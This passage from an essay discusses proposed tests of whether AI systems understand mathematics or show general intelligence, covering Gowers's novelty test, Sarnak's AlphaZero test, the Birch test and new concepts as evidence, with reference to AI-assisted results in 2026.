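If the Riemann result is not a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, that does not show that Claude failed to understand what it was doing. Suppose a mathematician writes out a proof in a private shorthand and dies before explaining it to anyone. Her computer also holds a formal version, which passes every check but is too long to read. She has left no proof that people can share, but she may have understood her argument perfectly. Conversely, a photocopier can produce a clear copy of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without understanding anything.

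Whether people can share a proof depends on the text and its readers. If someone finishes explaining the Riemann proof next year, it will become a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, but that won't change what Claude understood in November 2026.

Unreadable proofs may also have a simpler explanation. Gamburd points out that the most important reward in training a model on mathematics is the checker's verdict, which is the same for a clear proof and an obscure one. A model could therefore have useful insights and never learn to express them, but an unreadable proof isn't evidence of such insights either.

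An examiner could test whether a machine understands its proof by questioning it, as Turing's examiner questioned the writer of the sonnet. The evidence so far is mixed. AI systems, directed by people, wrote much of the text that now explains the Riemann proof. But according to McBurnett, Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts. Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees for the second batch of First Proof problems also found that AI solutions often treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments".

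A student who did this in an oral examination would worry the examiner, because knowing which step is hard is part of understanding a proof. This isn't conclusive evidence of poor understanding, since some excellent mathematicians explain their work badly. Anyone who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument would deny that a machine understands the proof, however good its explanation.

### Gowers's test

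At the end of his August essay, Gowers says it would be a good sign that language models had reached human level on a much wider class of mathematical problems if they started to prove theorems by new and surprising methods. These methods would be hard to find by accident but would seem beautiful and natural in hindsight.

His yardstick is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards make a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. At most 20 cards can be laid out with no set among them. The cap-set problem is to find how this maximum grows with *n* when the cards have *n* features and the deck has 3ⁿ cards.

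Before 2016 the best known upper limit was roughly 3ⁿ/*n*. The new method reduced it to about 2.756ⁿ. With 1,000 features, ignoring constant factors, the new limit is more than 10³³ times smaller. Gowers says the method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of activity followed as people found out what else it could do.

The test comes from Gowers's guess about how language models find proofs. If a proof takes 20 steps, with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible routes. A mathematician who can tell at each step that eight of the options are hopeless has only 2²⁰ routes left, or about a million. Gowers calls this ability a "nose". He suspects that models have less of it and compensate with wide knowledge and speed, trying many ideas until one works. Experts were often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decided that a suitable human expert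 could have found it quite easily with a small hint.

His own conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro gave him the same impression. The model's replies often included a claim to have reduced a problem to a narrower question. These claims sounded very promising at first, but no longer did after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

Mathematicians would judge the test by their own reactions. Gowers says it's hard to specify exactly what would count, but writes, "I think we'll recognise it when we see it". The cap-set proof suggests that they would recognise it, though it may take them a while to learn whether a method comes to seem natural. Gowers also raises the harder problem that a surprising idea might already be in the training data. So a pass, like any other claim of novelty, requires a search for earlier sources.

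Gowers suggests studying this by taking weaker models, shielding them to some extent from the mathematical literature, and seeing which problems they solve from a carefully designed set. He also wonders what would happen if training penalised a model for exploring too many dead ends. The model might then learn to judge which approaches are promising.

Few results up to August 2026 seem to pass these tests. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides them into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The most likely exception is the solution to Erdős problem 1196, which Liam Price obtained in the spring with a popular AI tool. According to Nature, the strategy surprised specialists. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared it to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

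People then cleaned up the solution, and eight authors, including Lichtman and Tao, expanded it into a paper. Its key idea also gives a cleaner proof of Erdős's primitive set conjecture, which is about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The method was surprising, people came to understand it, and it was useful elsewhere, so it seems to pass the test on a small scale. Months later, though, Gowers still thought that models had not quite developed a mathematical instinct.

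The Riemann proof meets part of the test. Alpöge found Claude's chain of theta lifts astonishing, and within ten days the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to related functions for whole families of number systems, though the extension so far assumes three published theorems. But nobody can say that a method seems natural in hindsight until they can explain it. Alpöge also guided the work, so a pass would belong to both Alpöge and Claude.

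Gowers doesn't claim that a pass would show general intelligence, and AlphaGo is a reason to avoid that claim. In 2016 AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, played a move that some commentators took for a mistake and experts later admired. Although AlphaGo could only play Go, the move was new, surprising and natural in hindsight.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero test

Sarnak's test avoids the problem of hidden sources by giving the machine no outside data or theory. He described it in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025, and again in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in August 2026. The examiners ask the machine whether the Ramanujan conjecture, as Ramanujan stated it, is true. A "yes" alone would be weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time, but the examiners could use a proof checker to judge a proof.

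In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan studied the numbers that appear when one multiplies out this product:

*x*(1 − *x*)²⁴(1 − *x*²)²⁴(1 − *x*³)²⁴… = *x* − 24*x*² + 252*x*³ − 1472*x*⁴ + 4830*x*⁵ − …

He conjectured that for any prime *p*, the number in front of *x*ᵖ, ignoring its sign, is at most 2*p*^(11/2). For *p* = 5, the limit is about 13,975 and the number is 4,830. Anyone with patience can check individual cases like this, but the general proof, which Pierre Deligne completed in the 1970s, relied on a large body of algebraic geometry built up over decades.

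Sarnak named the test after DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from the rules alone. He contrasts AlphaZero with Stockfish, a chess program that extends what people already know about the game. He expects theorem provers to help mathematicians much as Stockfish helps chess players. He says a prover with access to a database of formal mathematics would settle the Ramanujan conjecture instantly. Without the database, he predicts it would fail on the conjecture and on most other theorems whose proofs depend on abstract concepts and theories.

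Concepts matter so much because they shorten arguments, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every new term in a theory abbreviates a phrase of ten earlier terms. A single term ten layers up then stands for 10¹⁰ terms at the bottom. A prover without the definitions would have to find an enormously long argument or invent the definitions itself. Chess has nothing comparable, because its rules and pieces stay the same. Sarnak adds that the universe of mathematics is infinite and its theory undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every statement.

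No 2026 result passes the test, because the models behind all the famous proofs had learned from human mathematics. Gamburd classes the Navier–Stokes run with Stockfish because it started from a programme that people had developed, and the Riemann proof belongs in the same class. Sarnak feared that if his prediction was wrong and a machine passed, people would know that important statements were true without understanding why, and would have to rethink what mathematics is. Buzzard described just this situation in November, although the model responsible had not passed the test, since it had drawn on centuries of human work.

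Very few people would pass the test either, because it measures what a whole mathematical culture can do. Ramanujan learned from textbooks and could not prove his own conjecture. The proof took nearly sixty years and the work of several generations. Someone who had never had a mathematics lesson would be unlikely to get as far as algebra.

A failure would therefore be very weak evidence against AGI. Suppose a machine with AGI had a 1% chance of passing, and one without it had a 0.1% chance. If the estimated probability that a machine had AGI was 10% before the test, a failure would lower it to about 9.9%, while a pass would raise it to about 53%. A machine that passed might still be extraordinary only at mathematics.

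### The Birch test

The Birch test is for discoveries in general, which can be new patterns or conjectures as well as proofs. It takes its name from Bryan Birch, who gave his name to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Millennium problems. That conjecture grew out of experiments with numerical data. An online talk by Birch inspired the people at a Cambridge conference in 2024 to propose the test. As Yang-Hui He describes it, a discovery made with AI must be:

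- *Automatic.* People may not intervene in the choice of data, literature or algorithm.
- *Interpretable.* The result must mean something to a human expert. A neural network that makes correct predictions for reasons nobody can extract would not qualify.
- *Non-trivial.* The result must matter to other researchers, who are therefore the judges.

In November 2025 Yang-Hui He thought that nothing had passed the test and that perhaps three results had come close. One was "murmurations", a pattern he helped discover in equations called elliptic curves. If one keeps only the remainders after dividing by 5, for instance, the equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x* has 7 solutions, two more than the 5 one might expect. When other primes replace 5, the surplus or shortfall changes irregularly. But when researchers averaged it over thousands of similar curves, the average rose and fell in waves as the primes grew.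 Machine-learning tools helped reveal the pattern, which number theorists found both intelligible and important. The discovery wasn't automatic, because people had chosen the data and the methods.

The demand for automatic discovery is hard to interpret. People choose the training data and algorithm of every current model, so if the demand forbids those choices, no current model can pass. Yang-Hui He notes that some people think the test may be impossible to pass. Human mathematicians would have trouble too, because teachers choose much of what students read. A more reasonable version would let people build a system but not tailor it to a particular discovery.

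On that reading, the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 comes fairly close to passing. OpenAI's model was general-purpose, mathematicians could check its argument, and the conjecture had been open for 80 years. But Erdős posed the question and OpenAI chose it. That is a large omission in a test of discovery, because noticing that a question is worth asking can be most of the work of discovery. The Riemann proof is further from passing, since Alpöge guided it and nobody can yet fully interpret it.

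The test also gives little information about generality. Programs have produced conjectures in combinatorics since the late 1980s. If one of them found a single important conjecture by itself, it would pass even if it could do nothing else.

### Concepts as evidence

Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding interesting conjectures, and the right definitions and frameworks for approaching them, is "at least as important" as proving the conjectures. Their claim is about what matters in mathematics, and it takes a further argument to show that a new concept would be better evidence of general intelligence than a new proof.

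The best argument for treating useful new concepts as stronger evidence of general intelligence than a proof is that a machine is less likely to have learned to produce them through narrow training. A narrow machine may become extremely good at proof by practising against a program that checks its work, but no program can reliably judge whether a definition is fruitful. If a model regularly came up with concepts that mathematicians wanted to use, general ability would be a more likely explanation than that kind of practice.

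This is hard to turn into a test. Abouzaid and colleagues admit that they "do not have concrete proposals" for experiments that would measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, so First Proof tests only whether it can produce proofs.

Barkeshli and colleagues have at least drawn up criteria for a machine that makes mathematical discoveries by itself. In shortened form, the machine should:

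1. work in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts
2. produce proofs that others can verify
3. recognise whether a theorem is new to it, meaning not easily provable from what it knows
4. propose new theorems and prove them
5. propose new definitions and concepts
6. select a few of its proposals as especially interesting
7. give reasons for the selection
8. produce a research programme as well as individual proofs
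9. have independent evidence, such as human evaluation, that it selected well
10. keep making discoveries when it adds its results to its knowledge and starts again

A discovery only has to go beyond what the machine started with, so rediscovering something people already know can count. This makes the criteria fairer than Sarnak's test. The sixth criterion excludes a machine that runs forever, joining known theorems with "and" and reporting every result.

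The model behind OpenAI's October results clearly meets the second criterion. People gave it the problems, so the results show much less about the fourth, fifth and eighth criteria.

For the seventh criterion, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the machine could value a concept by how much it shortens proofs. If a definition takes 50 symbols to state and saves 20 each time it is used, using it 1,000 times makes a library 19,950 symbols shorter. This is a sensible measure, but new concepts may be good evidence of general intelligence partly because nobody has yet found a way to score them. If a developer used this measure as a reward, a narrow machine might become excellent at inventing definitions that shorten a library, and its success would be weaker evidence for the same reason that success at proof is.

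Human judgment is harder to train against but can be very slow. Évariste Galois was using groups by about 1830, but most mathematicians took decades to appreciate the idea. A panel that judged each new concept after five years would have given him a failing grade.

Inventing a concept isn't a sufficient test of general intelligence either. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with elementary ideas about sets and arrived at the concept of prime numbers. Lenat had given it many rules about which ideas were worth pursuing, and like the proof-finding program EQP, it could do nothing outside mathematics.

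The strongest candidate from 2026 is the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, though it arose in work that Alpöge was directing. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks the main lesson of the proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. Alpöge wrote that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".
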